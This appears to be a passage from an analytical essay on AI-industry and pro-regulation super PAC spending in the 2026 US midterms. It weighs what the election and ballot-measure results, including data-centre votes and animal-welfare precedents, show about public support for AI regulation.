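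Donors with a stake in AI policy funded both sides. Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money can't be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but paying for other work can free other donors' gifts for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among a small group of companies, executives and investors with "a clear interest in determining how AI is regulated". The group gave more than $180 million in total before the elections.

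Anthropic would have to obey any stricter rules, so its support for them is some evidence that it believes what it says about the danger. It could still gain if the rules resembled what it already does and cost its rivals more. Either way, Public First's budget reflects what a few rich supporters of regulation wanted, and is almost no evidence of how many voters agreed with them.

Public First also did not always support the candidate who wanted the toughest rules, so a vote against its candidate could be a vote for more regulation. In the Illinois primaries in March, both networks opposed progressives who called for relatively heavy regulation of AI and higher taxes on the wealthy, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee,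 who narrowly beat a progressive challenger.

### Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Three state lawmakers who had written or championed AI laws ran for the US House. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI developers. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the favourite in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan. Weigel thought at the time that the attack had helped Bores by making him the industry's best-known opponent.

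Leading the Future went on to spend more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

NDTV Profit suggests that Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's most prominent achievement. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. One critic of Leading the Future told Axios he thought the group's silence after the result showed it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. The group's attack might have lost Bores the four points he needed or lifted him into second place, but no one can tell without knowing how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the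 race.

Even if the money did defeat him, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Other politicians could learn from the race that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks but also millions in support.

Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI law, won a House seat. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win regardless of his views on AI. Still, his record of regulating AI didn't prevent him from winning in the city where much of the industry works.

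Manny Rutinel's victory is more informative because his Colorado district was competitive. He had promoted AI laws in the state legislature and made that record central to his campaign. He unseated the Republican Gabe Evans, whom the Public First network had spent $600,000 opposing. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that You Can Push Back, another super PAC focused on AI regulation, spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded it. But Evans had won the seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a small national swing to the Democrats could have defeated him.

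### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections*, which attributes the result to disapproval of the economy and of Trump's performance. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites the war in Iran and the tendency of the president's party to lose seats in midterm elections. Many supporters of AI regulation won because they were Democrats in a strong year for the party.

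Races in which supporters of stricter AI rules backed the Republican help to separate the effect of AI policy from that of party. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primary. Defending Our Values, a super PAC that favours stricter rules, spent nearly $857,000 supporting his Republican opponent, Scott Singer, but Moskowitz won. In Alabama's 2nd district, the Public First network spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary, but the Democrat beat him in November. Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

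Stan reports, based on *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In those races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which network had supported them. This is roughly what one would expect if few voters knew where the money came from or what it was for.

Voters could learn little about AI policy from the advertisements. Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One of its first advertisements called a Texas candidate a "Trump conservative" and mentioned AI only indirectly, as "American technology investment". In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly advertised their candidates' opposition to Trump. Support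 for these candidates therefore wasn't an endorsement of light rules for AI.

### Anger at data centres

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, concluded that supporting data centres "can't help you".

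Anger at data centres may well have hurt Graham in South Carolina. But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas the same night, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the losing Republican in Kansas. Since South Carolina was one of several Republican states to elect Democrats, its result seems less likely to have been specifically about AI.

Other Democrats also won after making data centres a campaign theme, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes these wins as part of a wider rejection of the industry, but also notes the strong national trend. A researcher could measure the theme's effect by comparing these Democrats with others who ran in similar places and said little about data centres. If both groups improved on their party's 2024 results by the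 same amount, the theme added nothing.

Both candidates in a Los Angeles House race were Democrats, so a difference in party can't explain the result. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI regulation, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting his challenger, who won. The result is consistent with voters punishing politicians friendly to the AI industry, but voters may have been tired of Gomez for other reasons, and a single race isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

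### Safe seats and what money bought

Leading the Future had an 85% success rate in large part because of the races it chose. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the group supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, and lost most of its competitive races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races.

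If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 43 winners even if its money changes no votes. A network that backs 5 near-certain winners and 12 candidates with even chances should expect about 11 winners out of 17. These numbers are invented, but they come close to both networks' real results. The difference between the real win rates, 85% and 59%, is therefore no evidence that voters preferred Leading the Future's policies.

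Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Large sums also failed to save struggling candidates. Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. But donors often send money late to campaigns that are already losing, as the super PACs did with Graham, who might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. The results do show that money could not reliably overcome a bad year for a candidate's party.

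A donor may also have reasons to support a candidate who would win anyway. A new member of Congress who remembers the help may agree to meet the donor, which can lead to a weaker bill. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that Leading the Future's spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office".

The 41 winning candidates backed by Leading the Future can't all be counted on to vote against AI regulation. Donalds received more than $2 million in advertising support and then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

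### How each side read the results

Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores said an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Some on the other side also saw a problem for the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said after the elections that her party's message about beating China had failed.

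Leading the Future could point to its many winners, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, counting independents who sit with them, so a gain of nine brings them to 56. They would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill. The growing party divide therefore matters to AI-safety groups even after a large Democratic victory.

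Carson's interpretation goes further than the results support. Voters elected many candidates who favour stricter rules, but they also elected Democrats backed by the industry and rejected Republicans backed by Public First. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results don't disprove that. The exit poll on AI and data centres also doesn't show which candidates gained from voters' concern.

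The polls are much better evidence than the elections that the public supports regulation, but the elections show that supporting it was safe for most candidates. Politicians now also talk publicly about the risk of extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their technology could cause human extinction. He had just won decisively in a state that Trump carried in 2024, so he evidently didn't expect the subject to embarrass his supporters.

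### What animal welfare won at the ballot box

Party and safe seats matter much less when people vote on a single policy instead of a candidate. Farmed animal welfare has done well in such votes, although Americans rated it lowest of the ten causes in Pulse. In 2016, about 78% of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Two years later, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and also applied to products from other states.

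Probably few of these voters thought hens were the most important issue in the country, but a ballot measure counts every vote equally, however much the voter cares. In the imagined district where 70,000 voters support tests for AI models and 20,000 oppose them, the representative had reason to reject the bill. On a ballot measure, the same people would approve the tests by 78% to 22% if everyone with an opinion voted.

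A ballot measure needs a committed minority as well as a mildly sympathetic majority, because campaigners must draft it, collect signatures and pay for advertising. They can do this only in a state or city that allows citizens to propose laws.

Sympathy for animals doesn't guarantee that a ballot measure will pass. In 2024 about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected Measure J, which would have phased out large livestock farms within three years. Proposition 12 required farmers to give animals more room, and most Californians would notice only higher prices for eggs or bacon. Measure J would have closed local businesses, whose owners and workers could explain to their neighbours what they stood to lose. Sonoma is also a farming county, so its voters were not typical of the state. But the contrast is consistent with Rethink Priorities' wording test, in which people liked reducing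 suffering on factory farms far more than ending factory farming.

A low-priority cause is therefore most likely to win a direct vote when the measure is moderate, most people already lean towards it, and its costs are small or fall on people far away. An organised local group with a lot to lose can defeat the measure even if voters sympathise with its aim.

Data centres met most of these conditions in November 2026. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The two outlets evidently counted differently, but voters clearly favoured restrictions. The companies usually came from elsewhere, while local residents would have faced the noise and the electricity bills. That gave voters a personal stake that few people have in hen welfare, so these victories are a poor guide to how a measure about catastrophic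 risk would do.

A state measure requiring safety tests for advanced AI would be more like Proposition 12. Ruth, the imagined teacher in Ohio, could vote for the tests and would probably never notice a difference in her own life. A measure to ban advanced AI would be more like Measure J, because millions of people use the products and would hear that they were about to lose them.

The main difference from animal welfare is that AI regulation has wealthier opponents. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, and its donors could easily add more. They would only need to persuade Ruth that this measure was badly written or would send jobs to another state, not that AI is harmless. If she voted for it anyway and it passed, Congress could still override it with the single set of national rules that Leading the Future wants, and few members would expect to lose their seats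 for doing so.
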